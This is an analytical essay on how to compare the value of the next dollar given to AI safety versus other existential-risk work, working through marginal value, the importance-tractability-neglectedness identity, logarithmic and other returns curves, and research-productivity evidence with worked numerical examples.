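# Comparing the value of the next dollar in AI safety and in other existential-risk work under different returns curves

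## What has to be known to compare the next dollar across risks

An existential risk is a threat that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and foundations, private donors and governments fund work to make each less likely. Researchers usually rate AI the largest of these risks, which gives a donor a reason to put the next dollar into AI safety (research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe). But philanthropists now put far more money into AI safety than into work on some of the other risks, which is a reason to give elsewhere. Most of the writing on how to weigh these reasons comes from effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to do the most good with their resources, and most of its methods come from economics.

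A donor adds one dollar to what others already spend, and that dollar is worth the danger it removes. A huge risk can be a poor place to put it if other funders have already paid for the useful work, or if nobody knows what to try next. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, frames the same choice in terms of time, asking where an extra year of work would have the greatest impact.

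Cotton-Barratt (2016), in a talk that compares doing good to digging for gold, imagined two goldfields. One holds a little gold that is very easy to get out, and the other holds much more in total. A lone digger should start on the small field, but the next ten people should go to the big one, because by then most of the easy gold is gone. The big field has higher absolute priority, Cotton-Barratt's term for the priority that matters when a whole society is deciding how much to put into each field overall. An individual or a small group adding to what others do should go by marginal priority, which depends on how much work people have already done.

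Christopher Freiman gives a starker example in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (2025). Hundreds of children are drowning in a lake, and the town is organising the building of a fence. A volunteer can help build it or act as a lifeguard and save several children. The fence is worth far more than one lifeguard's work, but the volunteer should still be a lifeguard, because Freiman stipulates that the fence will have either enough builders without the volunteer or too few even with them. If one more builder had a small chance of getting the fence finished, the answer would depend on how small that chance was.

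It is easy to slip back into asking which risk is larger. *A pseudo mathematical formulation of direct work choice*, an essay from August 2022, compares careers in AI and in biological risk. By its rule, if AI risk is around a hundred times larger, a person should probably work on AI unless they could achieve next to nothing there or have a roughly thousandfold advantage in biology. The rule leaves out other people's spending. It also counts the size of the risk twice, because the essay's example of "personal tractability" is the expected reduction in extinction probability from someone's years of work, which already includes the size of the risk and is enough to settle the choice.

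### Marginal and average value

The marginal value of spending on a risk is the risk reduction that the next dollar buys. The average value is the total risk reduction so far divided by total spending. Suppose funders have spent $100 million in field A and cut the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, an average of 0.01 points per million. The best projects in A are now funded, and another million would buy only 0.002 points. In field B, funders have spent $10 million and cut the chance by 0.05 points, an average of 0.005 points per million, and another million would buy 0.004 points. The next million would therefore reduce risk twice as much in B, even though the average is twice as high in A.

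Cotton-Barratt's real example of this is mass vaccination, which was extremely cost-effective to fund until the Gates Foundation paid for much of it. The average cost-effectiveness of those vaccinations hasn't changed, but the best opportunity left for a new donor in global health is less cost-effective.

Past results show the average return and, with good records, the return on the last dollar, but not the return on the next one. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) describes how charity evaluators work out the past rate of return and predict that the next dollar will do about as well. The paper calls this "myopic marginalism" and shows how it fails with the example of a farmer who needs to clear heavy lumps of rock from a field. One person can't lift a lump, but two can. The first worker therefore adds nothing, while a second, equally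 strong worker adds a whole lifted lump. A farmer who hired one worker, saw no result and extrapolated would never hire another. Any estimate of the return on the next dollar is a forecast, which requires some view of how results change as effort grows.

Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears write the good done per dollar donated as a product of several factors, one of which is how much a charity's budget grows when somebody gives. If a large foundation would have filled the gap anyway, that factor can be zero however good the charity is, a problem they call the "hidden zero". So a comparison between fields also has to assume that the extra dollar raises the field's total funding.

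### The importance, tractability and neglectedness identity

The figures in this example are illustrative and aren't meant to match real estimates of risk or spending. AI risk is 10%, and people have spent $2,000 million on reducing it. Another risk is 1%, and people have spent $40 million on reducing that. The risk ratio (AI risk divided by the other risk) is 10, and the spending ratio is 50. The example also assumes that the same total spending would remove the same share of either risk. Real fields surely differ in this respect, but the assumption isolates the effect of spending.

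Effective altruists usually make such comparisons by splitting the value of an extra dollar into three factors:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in spending) × (percentage increase in spending ÷ extra dollar)

From left to right, these are importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the best-known version, with "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability. 80,000 Hours scored solvability qualitatively until early 2017, then redefined it as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. With solvability expressed as a number, the three factors multiply to give the good done per dollar.

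They multiply out because everything in the middle cancels. Cotton-Barratt calls the factorisation "mathematically trivial" and defends it on the ground that the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. In symbols, let R be the size of a risk, S the total spending on it, and f(S) the returns curve, meaning the share of the risk that S dollars of work remove. Write f′(S) for the slope of that curve at S, the extra share removed per extra dollar. Then importance is R, tractability is S × f′(S), neglectedness is 1/S, and

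R × [S × f′(S)] × [1/S] = R × f′(S).

The S's cancel for any curve that has a slope, whether it bends down, bends up or is straight. Because the identity holds for all of these curves, it can't be used to work out which one applies. The table below shows three invented curves, chosen to agree when spending is $100 million.

| Returns curve | Share solved by 1% more spending, at $100m | Share solved by 1% more spending, at $200m | Share solved by the next $1m, at $100m | Share solved by the next $1m, at $200m |
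|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Straight line | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Rising with the square of spending | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

At $100 million, all three problems have the same tractability and neglectedness. Once funders have doubled the total, the next million does half as much as before for one problem, the same for another, and twice as much for the third. In every row, tractability times neglectedness gives the right answer if someone has measured tractability again at the new level of spending.

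Spending is fairly easy to look up but tractability is mostly guesswork, so people commonly assume that two problems are about equally tractable and compare them on importance and neglectedness. The best-known defence of this shortcut is *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay from May 2022. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, for the same 10% chance, and few solvable problems seem that hard. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling, which is also rare, so most problems should fall within a range of about 100x. As the essay acknowledges, this argument assumes logarithmic returns, under which each doubling removes the same share of the problem. It gives the counterexample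 of a pile of trash in a backyard, where paying for twice the haulage removes about twice the trash, so tractability rises with spending. A commenter under the essay described the logarithmic model as essentially an "ignorance prior", to be assumed before learning how a problem works. The commenter offered COVID vaccines as a case where people knew better, since going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved next to nothing and going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have achieved a lot.

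People who use the shortcut often leave out the caveat. If a 1% increase in spending always solves the same share of the problem, returns must be logarithmic, so anyone who holds tractability fixed while spending varies is assuming logarithmic returns, even if they don't say so.

In the running example, the choice of returns curve determines which risk the next dollar should go to. An extra $1 million raises AI spending by 0.05% and spending on the other risk by 2.5%. AI is ten times as important and a fiftieth as neglected, so its next dollar is worth more only if its tractability is more than five times the other's. If tractability is equal, the next dollar is worth five times as much when spent on the other risk. If returns in both fields follow the same straight line, tractability is fifty times higher at $2,000 million than at $40 million, and the next dollar is worth ten times as much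 when spent on AI.

The 80,000 Hours scoring tables give the same result in points. Every two points stand for a factor of ten, and the user adds the scores. Removing a 10% extinction risk scores 16 for scale, and removing a 1% risk scores 14. Interpolating in the spending table gives neglectedness scores of about 3.4 for AI and 6.8 for the other risk. With equal solvability scores, the other risk leads by 1.4 points, or about fivefold, and this lead depends on those scores being equal. 80,000 Hours treats any gap of three points or less as closer to a toss-up, which seems right for numbers this uncertain.

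Defining tractability by a doubling of spending causes a smaller problem, because a doubling is a large step. In this example it means another $2,000 million for AI and another $40 million for the other risk, so a score based on doublings compares average returns over very different amounts of spending. On the three curves in the table, doubling from $100 million solves 6.9%, 10% and 15% of the problem, although the next dollar solves the same share on each. The doubling figure is right for a foundation about to double a field's funding, but for somebody giving $10,000 it is an approximation whose accuracy depends on the curve.

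### The four inputs

Without the cancelling terms, marginal value is R × f′(S): the size of the risk times the slope of the returns curve at current spending. To compare two risks on that basis, someone has to supply

1. the size of each risk, measured so that it matches the "share" on the curve (an estimate of the risk left after today's efforts goes with a share of the *remaining* risk, which is how 80,000 Hours words its solvability question);
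2. total spending on each, counted in the same way for both;
3. the response to spending, or how large a share of each risk a given sum removes;
4. the shape of the returns curve, or how that response changes as the total grows.

Published comparisons usually give a figure for risk size and often one for spending. The response is harder to pin down, and people often leave the shape to whatever the framework implies. When both fields respond alike at equal spending, they share one curve, and the value of AI's next dollar relative to the other risk's is

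10 × f′(2,000) ÷ f′(40), with spending in millions of dollars.

In the example, the next dollar is worth more in AI safety if and only if the returns curve at $2,000 million is still more than a tenth as steep as it was at $40 million.

Multiplying a best guess for R by a best guess for the slope is safe only if the two uncertainties are independent. Suppose AI risk is equally likely to be 19%, in a world where no affordable research helps, or 1%, in a world where research works normally. The average risk is 10% and the average slope is half the normal one, so multiplying the averages gives 5% times the normal slope. But research helps only in the 1% world, which has a 50% chance of being the real one, so the true expected value is 0.5% times the normal slope, a tenth of the first estimate.

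Removing one risk is also worth less if another is going to end the world anyway, so *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* recommends judging work by its effect on total risk. If the two risks are independent, cutting AI risk by one percentage point raises the chance of surviving both by 0.99 points, and cutting the other risk by one point raises it by 0.90. That favours AI by about 10%, which is negligible next to ratios of 10 and 50, though the difference would matter if one of the risks were close to certain.

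### Three families of returns curve

On a graph of the share of the risk removed against total spending, a logarithmic curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, more and more slowly, without ever becoming level. A critical-mass curve stays near zero until total spending reaches some threshold, and then rises sharply. An increasing-returns curve bends upward because each dollar achieves more than the one before, but it must eventually level off because nobody can remove more than the whole risk, so the full curve is S-shaped.

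80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are the norm and most likely logarithmic. It allows that increasing returns might hold at very small scales within a problem area, and finds them more plausible inside single organisations. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, however, lists diminishing marginal returns among the methodological assumptions that critics of effective altruism should attack. This disagreement matters most for the small field. Its $40 million puts it on the steep early part of a logarithmic curve, where an extra dollar achieves the most. If returns instead depend on reaching a critical mass, the small field could still be on the flat part of the curve, below the threshold, while AI safety could already be past it.

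## Logarithmic returns and the rule they give

A logarithmic curve follows from not knowing how hard a problem is. Suppose a problem has a fixed difficulty D, so that spending D in total solves it completely and spending any less achieves nothing. If D were known, the returns curve would be a single step. But research funders often don't know D even to the nearest power of ten, and averaging over the possible positions of the step gives a smooth slope. Cotton-Barratt worked through this model in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), written for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in effective altruism. The paper's examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values.

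The simplest way to express this ignorance is a log-uniform distribution, under which D is as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $1,000 million and $2,000 million. It needs a lower limit x, the least spending that could plausibly solve the problem, and an upper limit y, the spending that would surely be enough. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then the fraction of the range that z has covered, measured in logarithms:

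chance of success by z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x), for z between x and y.

Raising total spending from z₀ to z₁ therefore adds

ln(z₁/z₀) ÷ ln(y/x)

to the chance of success. The gain depends only on the proportion by which spending grows and on the width of the range. If y is a thousand times x (three orders of magnitude), a doubling adds ln 2 ÷ ln 1,000, or about 10 percentage points. Going from $10 million to $20 million adds those 10 points, and so does going from $1,000 million to $2,000 million, at a hundred times the cost. Over six orders of magnitude a doubling adds only 5 points, because the same total chance of success has to stretch over twice as many doublings.

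For very small additions, the formula becomes a slope of 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)) per dollar, which is inversely proportional to spending. Solving the problem would remove the risk, so the chance of success equals the expected share of the risk removed. This slope is therefore the f′(S) needed to compare risks.

### When the log-uniform assumption is reasonable

The model is meant for problems that need solving only once and can't easily be compared with earlier ones. Answering a research question is the main example, and changing a law by lobbying may be another. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but it repeats a known task, so planners can estimate its cost fairly well and the number of laptops rises steadily with spending.

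As a rough test of ignorance, the Global Priorities Project suggests that no tenfold range should hold more than 30% of the probability, though that threshold is adjustable. Spreading the probability evenly over three orders of magnitude narrowly fails, since each tenfold range then holds a third. Real beliefs also tend to put more probability in the middle than at the ends. In the example that Cotton-Barratt drew, the flat distribution was never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range, which is good for such a crude model. But if it were too high by a factor of two for one field and too low by a factor of two for another, the comparison between them would be off by a factor of four.

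The assumption fails when people know something definite about the cost. A project may combine research of unknown difficulty with a predictable job that costs 1,000 units. It then cannot succeed on less than 1,000 units, and there may be a high probability that it needs only slightly more. Another project may have a slow, repetitive method that would certainly work for 100,000 units, and some hope of finding a quicker one. Returns are then roughly logarithmic at low spending, but the chance of success jumps near 100,000. If people can estimate the whole difficulty to within a factor of two or three, the project needs a critical mass of spending and the logarithmic curve is a poor guide.

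Some problems may also be impossible, and a log-uniform distribution with an upper limit gives that possibility zero probability. In a reply to a reader, Cotton-Barratt corrects for this by multiplying the value of working on a problem by the probability that it is solvable.

### Fields made of many problems

Reducing a large risk usually involves solving several different problems. Reducing the risk from pandemics, for example, involves better detection, faster vaccines, protective equipment and a lot of legal work. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to fields like this and finds that their actual returns, as well as their expected returns, can be logarithmic.

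A field might have ten problems that cost about $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally worth solving. Researchers who start with the cheapest solve the first ten for $10 million, the next ten for another $100 million and the last ten for another $1,000 million. Each group brings the same benefit but costs ten times as much as the one before. Over the whole range, total benefit therefore grows logarithmically with spending, though in small steps.

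The argument works only if the problems' difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and their benefits are broadly similar in size and largely unrelated to difficulty. If a single discovery would remove most of a risk, the curve has one big step, and the model of a single problem with unknown difficulty fits better.

Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, with researchers splitting their effort equally among all the unsolved problems. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, the next unit of effort was worth about a quarter as much after 1,000 units as after 200. A logarithmic curve would give a fifth. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, its value fell by a factor of only 1.4, rather than the 2 a logarithmic curve would give. By then researchers had solved 81 of the problems and were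 concentrating on the remaining 19. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this departure from the logarithmic curve matters much in practice, because a growing field usually finds new questions faster than it uses up the old ones. I expect it to matter most in a narrow field with a fixed list of things to do.

Either derivation gives a reason to expect roughly logarithmic returns before looking at data, but measurements of real research fields could overturn that expectation. Funders do use the curve. The March 2024 essay *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* quotes the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as treating returns to its grants as logarithmic by default.

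### The rule that compares two ratios

On a logarithmic curve, the marginal value of spending on a risk is k × R ÷ S, where R is the size of the risk, S is total spending on it and k is 1 ÷ ln(y/x). If the range of possible difficulty is equally wide for both risks, k is the same for both and cancels. The next dollar is then worth more on the other risk when

R(other) ÷ S(other) > R(AI) ÷ S(AI),

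which rearranges to

S(AI) ÷ S(other) > R(AI) ÷ R(other).

In words, the other risk wins when the spending ratio exceeds the risk ratio.

In the running example, the spending ratio is 50 and the risk ratio is 10, so the next dollar is worth five times as much in work on the other risk as in AI safety. If AI risk were 100 times as large as the other risk, the next dollar would be worth twice as much in AI safety. *A pseudo mathematical formulation of direct work choice* gives a risk ratio of about 3 between AI and biological risk, recalled from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. With that ratio, the next dollar would be worth more in biological risk work once spending on AI safety passed three times the spending on biological risk.

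The rule assumes that doubling spending achieves the same in both fields, so it doesn't require an estimate of how much a doubling achieves. But an error in either ratio changes the answer by the same factor. Somebody who overlooks $160 million of the $200 million spent on the other risk will think the next dollar is worth five times as much there as in AI safety, when it is worth the same in both.

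There is a complication in fields that have been at work for some time. The odds so far are those from before anyone began. If researchers have spent z and would have recognised success, they know that D is larger than z. The Global Priorities Project handles this by cutting off the part of the range already covered, which raises the chance of success from the next dollar to

1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)).

This version applies if R means the danger left today and the problem is still unsolved. Suppose D lies between $10 million and $10 billion for both risks. Spending on AI safety, at $2 billion, is a fifth of the upper limit, while spending in the other field is 1/250 of it. The correction therefore helps AI safety much more, and cuts the other risk's lead from 5 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1.

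That large change comes from the bold assumption that another $8,000 million would certainly solve AI safety. With an upper limit of $1 trillion, the lead is about 3 to 1. The Global Priorities Project also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and gives a chance of α/z. A smaller α makes extreme difficulty more likely. If α is the same for both fields, the lead is 5 to 1 again. So the simple rule suits a donor who can't say how much funding would make success certain, but it overstates the value of giving to the small field if the large one is close to that amount.

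### How to divide a larger gift

A lead of 5 to 1 applies only to the next dollar, because the smaller field's marginal value falls as it receives more money. The marginal values of the two fields are equal when R ÷ S is the same for both, so total spending on each risk should be proportional to the size of the risk. With a risk ratio of 10, AI safety should end up with ten times as much money as the other field, even though the next dollar should go to the other field. This illustrates Cotton-Barratt's distinction between absolute and marginal priority.

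Each field's part of a new gift is its proportional share of the total, which includes the gift and both fields' existing spending, minus what the field already has. Nobody can take back money already spent, so a field that already has more than its share gets nothing. In the running example, a gift of $100 million brings the total to $2,140 million.

| Risk ratio | Other field's proportional share of the total | Other field gets | AI safety gets |
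|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $195m | $100m | nothing |
| 20 | $102m | $62m | $38m |
| 100 | $21m | nothing | $100m |

At a risk ratio of 10, the other field would still have less than its share of funding after receiving the whole gift. It could absorb $160 million before the next dollar was worth as much in AI safety. The gift should be split only if the risk ratio is between about 14 and 53. All of it should go to the other field at lower ratios and to AI safety at higher ones.

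The other field's advantage is smaller over the whole gift than for the first dollar. Suppose AI risk is 10%, the other risk is 1%, and doubling spending in either field removes 10% of its risk. Putting all $100 million into the other field multiplies its spending by 3.5 and removes about 18% of its risk, or 0.18 percentage points. Putting it all into AI safety raises spending there by 5% and removes 0.07 points. The gift still reduces risk about 2.6 times as much in the other field.

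The exact split doesn't matter much either. If the risk ratio is 20 because the other risk is only 0.5%, the best division removes 0.095 percentage points of risk in total. Giving everything to the other field would remove 0.090 points, or 95% as much, while giving everything to AI safety would remove 0.07. Getting the risk ratio badly wrong would matter much more.

### How far tractability can tip the balance

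If a doubling achieves more in one field than in the other, spending should be proportional to risk size times tractability, not to risk size alone. People sometimes use tractability to offset a very large difference in risk. Thomas Kwa's May 2022 essay on the hundredfold range of tractability opens with an example. Amy thinks cause A is 300 times larger in scale than cause B. Bernard agrees, but says A might be 100 times less tractable, in which case B should get a third as much money as A. The factor of 300 is realistic. Kwa gets it from Ord's estimate of 0.1% for existential risk from nuclear war over the next century and a figure of around 30% for AI, which Kwa attributes to many AI alignment researchers (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

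Bernard's arithmetic is fine, but Kwa thinks the factor of 100 is a very strong claim because it spans the whole plausible range of tractability. Doubling the resources would have to give a 1% chance of solving A and a near-certain chance of solving B. 80,000 Hours allows four orders of magnitude for tractability in its scoring tables, but Kwa thinks the problems people choose to analyse span only two or three.

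The log-uniform model helps show how strong Bernard's claim is. Kwa's baseline of a 10% chance per doubling corresponds to a difficulty that is uncertain over three orders of magnitude. A doubling would add only 1 percentage point if the uncertainty covered 30 orders of magnitude, but hardly anyone is that ignorant about the cost of a solvable problem. It would add 100 points only if people knew the difficulty to within a factor of two. As the uncertainty grows from two orders of magnitude to six, the gain from a doubling falls only from 15 points to 5. So if both problems are solvable and current spending is inside the plausible range for each, their tractabilities should be within a factor of about three of each other.

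A much lower tractability has to come from somewhere else, and Kwa lists the main possibilities:

- Returns may be far from logarithmic, so that the next doubling is unusually unproductive.
- The problem may be impossible, as teleportation is if the laws of physics forbid it.
- Nobody may have a plan of attack. Even if physics permits teleportation, a researcher today wouldn't know where to begin, and the best first step might be to study some other part of physics in the hope that it helps.

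Anyone who says that AI safety is 100 times less tractable than preventing nuclear war should give a specific reason. A 90% chance that no method can work would justify a factor of ten, and other people can examine that estimate. Saying that AI safety seems very hard doesn't justify much of a discount on a logarithmic curve, because a hard problem with a wide range of possible costs can still offer a fair return on the next doubling of spending.

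Kwa offered the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a very difficult problem that humanity would have a good chance of solving with a thousand times the resources. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic found a proof in November 2026 while working with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. It bears out Kwa's guess that the problem was within reach, but it is weaker evidence about the value of doubling resources, because AI changed how much a given amount of money could achieve, and the proof didn't require a thousand times as much of the old kind of effort.

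The hundredfold range is a good answer to Bernard but not much help in a close comparison. The margin in the running example is a factor of five, and with a risk ratio of 100 it is a factor of two. Both are well inside Kwa's range, and even the narrower threefold range could reverse the second result. A donor facing a margin that small has to look at what the money would pay for in each field.

Kwa's limit also applies to problems, not people. *A pseudo mathematical formulation of direct work choice* uses it when discussing whether someone could be a thousand times more useful in biology than in AI, but notes that an individual's tractability isn't quite the same as a problem's. A virologist with political connections might be far more useful in biosecurity than in AI safety, even if another $1 million would achieve about the same share of progress in either field.

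### Where the curve breaks down

Marginal value on a logarithmic curve is proportional to 1 ÷ S, so it grows without limit as spending approaches zero. Suppose a risk has a 0.001% chance of ending humanity and people have spent $100 on it so far. AI risk is 10,000 times larger, but spending on AI safety is 20 million times larger, so by the simple rule the next dollar is 2,000 times as valuable when spent on the smaller risk. Anyone could get a similar result by thinking of a danger that nobody has worked on.

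*pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* helps explain where the infinity comes from. Suppose funders take opportunities in order, starting with the most cost-effective. Returns are logarithmic if halving the cost-effectiveness they will accept always doubles the amount they can spend. Going back towards the first dollar, they could spend half as much at twice the cost-effectiveness, a quarter as much at four times, and so on forever. Each of these infinitely many stages does the same amount of good. As a commenter under the essay observes, the first thing anyone does in the field would have to produce infinite value. In a real field, even the best opportunity has finite value.

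In the log-uniform model, the infinity at zero comes from using the formula below x, where the chance of success is zero. Using it above y gives a chance of success above 100%. Similarly, if each doubling of spending removes 10% of a risk, starting from $1 million, then reaching $2,000 million takes about 11 doublings and removes about 110% of the risk. This can be avoided by having each doubling remove 10% of the *remaining* risk. Eleven doublings then leave about 31% of the original risk, and no amount of spending can remove more than all of it. If R is the risk left today, marginal value is still proportional to R ÷ S, so the rule comparing the two ratios still holds. However, this change doesn't remove the infinity at zero.

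A common repair for the low end is to replace ln(S) with

ln(1 + S/S₀),

where S₀ is a level of spending that the user chooses. The curve now starts at zero when spending is zero, and its slope is proportional to 1 ÷ (S₀ + S), which is finite everywhere. At S₀ the next dollar achieves half as much as the very first one did. Well above S₀ the curve is almost the same as the ordinary logarithmic one. It still climbs past 100% eventually, so it needs a ceiling as well.

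When spending is well below S₀, the curve is nearly a straight line. If S₀ is $1 million, a field with $100 and a field with $10,000 get almost the same credit for being neglected, so their ranking depends on the size of each risk. With that S₀, the next dollar for the tiny risk in the example goes from 2,000 times as valuable as a dollar for AI safety to one-fifth as valuable.

The choice of S₀ affects larger fields too. The next dollar is now worth more when spent on the other risk if (S(AI) + S₀) ÷ (S(other) + S₀) exceeds the risk ratio. The results below are for the running example, with a risk ratio of 10.

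| S₀ | Adjusted spending ratio | Better use of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $1m | 49 | Other risk, by 4.9 to 1 |
| $10m | 40 | Other risk, by 4.0 to 1 |
| $100m | 15 | Other risk, by 1.5 to 1 |
| $1,000m | 2.9 | AI safety, by 3.5 to 1 |

The next dollar is worth the same in both fields when S₀ is about $178 million. No theory fixes S₀, but a donor can estimate it by asking how much a field could spend before its next dollar achieved only half as much as its first. For a field that needs a few researchers and a small office, $1 million to $10 million seems about right, and values in that range hardly change the other risk's lead. A field whose first useful project is a $200 million programme would need a much larger S₀, and its $40 million of existing spending would no longer suggest that cheap opportunities are left.

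## How steeply returns to research diminish

On a logarithmic curve, ten times the spending leaves a tenth of the slope. Real returns to research might fall off faster or more slowly than that. To cover the possibilities, let the slope of the returns curve be

f′(S) = c × S^(−η),

where S is total spending, as before, and c sets how much a field achieves at a given level of spending. The exponent η (the Greek letter eta) is the steepness. Logarithmic returns have η = 1. At η = 0 the curve is a straight line, and at η = 0.5 the total achieved grows with the square root of spending. Above 1 the total approaches a ceiling. At η = 2, for example, each doubling of spending delivers half of whatever was still left to gain. Below 0, returns increase.

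### The break-even steepness

If c is the same for both risks, the next dollar is worth more on the other risk when

R(other) × S(other)^(−η) > R(AI) × S(AI)^(−η),

which rearranges to

S(AI) ÷ S(other) > [R(AI) ÷ R(other)]^(1/η).

The spending ratio has to exceed the risk ratio raised to the power 1/η. The table applies this to a risk ratio of 10, and its last column uses the running example's spending ratio of 50.

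| Steepness η | Slope left after ten times the spending | Spending ratio that offsets a risk ratio of 10 | Better use of the next dollar in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none is large enough | AI safety, by 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 100 | AI safety, by 1.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | Other risk, by 5 to 1 |
| 2 | 1% | 3.2 | Other risk, by 250 to 1 |

Somewhere between 0.5 and 1 the two fields tie. Setting the two sides equal and taking logarithms gives the break-even steepness:

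η* = ln(risk ratio) ÷ ln(spending ratio).

In the running example, the break-even figure is ln 10 ÷ ln 50, or 0.59. If AI risk were 100 times as large as the other risk, it would be 1.18. A donor should give to AI safety if they think returns diminish more slowly than the break-even figure, and to work on the other risk if they think returns diminish faster.

At a spending ratio of 50, raising η by 0.1 shifts the comparison by a factor of 1.5 towards the other risk. An error of 0.4 in η therefore changes the result almost as much as a fivefold error in the risk ratio. The comparison also depends on differences in c. If AI safety work would achieve twice as much as the other work at equal spending, the donor should double the risk ratio in the formula, which raises the break-even η to 0.77. If it would achieve half as much, the break-even η falls to 0.41.

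A real curve needn't have the same steepness everywhere. The comparison uses only the slopes at $40 million and $2,000 million, so the relevant η is the average steepness between them. With S₀ at $100 million, the repaired logarithm ln(1 + S/S₀) has an average η of 0.69 over this range, which is why it gave the other risk a lead of only 1.5 to 1.

Grantmakers can estimate η by considering the projects they turn down. On a logarithmic curve (η = 1), halving the minimum cost-effectiveness they require doubles the total they can spend. If halving it would let them spend four times as much, η is 0.5. The break-even η of 0.59 corresponds to spending about 3.2 times as much.

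### Research productivity and the choice of scale

The best-known measurements come from growth economists. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. Across various industries, products and firms, they found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Their leading example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Maintaining that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

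Carl Shulman cites evidence of diminishing returns to research as one of several reasons to expect diminishing returns in philanthropy. Many of the causes that effective altruists favour involve research, and philanthropy's greatest successes came from innovation. If research in general has diminishing returns, research on existential risks probably does too.

A critic replied that needing more researchers per percentage point of growth is compatible with constant or rising absolute gains per researcher. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but it now adds about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many per chip per year. The critic thought donors should care about these absolute gains. We don't value a health programme by the percentage it adds to all the lives saved so far. Equitable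 Growth's *Should-Read* made a similar comment on an earlier version of the study, accepting that ideas are getting harder to find in the study's "level-log specification" but asking why that should be the benchmark.

For computer chips, the arithmetic supports the critic. If the effort needed for a doubling rose 18-fold while density rose a millionfold, density has grown roughly as the fifth power of cumulative effort. Returns are logarithmic (η = 1) when progress is measured in doublings, but the same history gives an η of about −4, an extreme case of increasing returns, when progress is measured in transistors.

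The critic's point is weaker for the economy as a whole. Davidson (2022), in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, a report for Open Philanthropy, uses the same economists' estimate for total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and machinery combined) in the United States from 1930 to 2015. Davidson defines an idea as whatever raises productivity by 1%. Each time productivity doubles, the next idea takes about five times as much effort to find. The number of ideas from one more researcher-year is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the total researcher-years so far. If the 100th researcher-year yields a hundredth of an idea, the 200th yields a two-hundredth, so η is again 1.

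Davidson notes that the absolute gain might still shrink, hold steady or grow, depending on how fast ideas get harder to find. It shrinks with Davidson's own figure, a fivefold increase in the effort per idea each time productivity doubles. The effort per idea then rises with productivity to the power 2.4. Cumulative effort does too, so productivity is proportional to cumulative effort to the power 0.42. The slope of that curve is proportional to cumulative effort to the power −0.58, which means that absolute gains in productivity diminish, but with an η of 0.58 instead of 1.

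If the benefit of research follows percentage gains, the next dollar in the running example is worth five times as much on the other risk as on AI safety. If it follows absolute gains, the dollar is worth about the same in either field, because 0.58 is almost exactly the steepness at which the two break even.

The shape of a returns curve depends on how returns are measured, so any claim about how fast they diminish has to specify the measure. To compare risks, the measure has to be the share of the risk removed. Transistor counts, productivity and published papers are all proxies for this, and how good they are depends on how research reduces the risk.

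In pandemic preparedness, for example, researchers might cut the time needed to make a vaccine from 300 days to 150, and then to 75. The two advances are equal in percentage terms, but if deaths avoided are proportional to days saved, the first is worth twice as much. For a field that faces a list of separate dangers, where one finding can remove each danger, the natural scale is the number of findings.

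Some safety methods reduce every remaining danger by the same proportion. Suppose that every $500 million of research halves the risk, however much research came before. A 10% risk falls to 5%, then 2.5%, then 1.25%. Each $500 million removes fewer percentage points than the last, but the same share of the remaining risk. If R is the risk left today, it already includes this decline, so the steepness η should be 0. A positive η would count the decline twice and undervalue the next dollar in the larger field.

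Shulman also made an argument that doesn't depend on growth statistics. A very cheap way of doing good can't keep constant or increasing returns up to very large sums, because its effects would become impossible. Spending trillions of dollars at $100 per life saved would save more people than exist, and the probability of extinction can't fall below zero. This rules out treating risk reduction like the number of transistors on a chip. An η of −4 would make the next dollar for AI safety tens of millions of times as valuable as a dollar for the other risk, which isn't credible. But a ceiling shows only that returns must diminish eventually. A field that has removed 5% of a risk could still see constant returns over a large amount of further spending.

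### Evidence from grants and budgets

Growth economists also allow for crowding, which occurs when many people work on a subject in the same year and some duplicate each other's work. Davidson assumes that the marginal dollar in a given year produces 75% as much progress as the average dollar, so progress grows with annual spending to the power 0.75, and η is 0.25. Davidson knows of no data that settle the figure and thinks anything from 40% to 100% could be right, which puts η between 0 and 0.6. Over nearly all of that range, the next dollar in the running example is worth more in AI safety.

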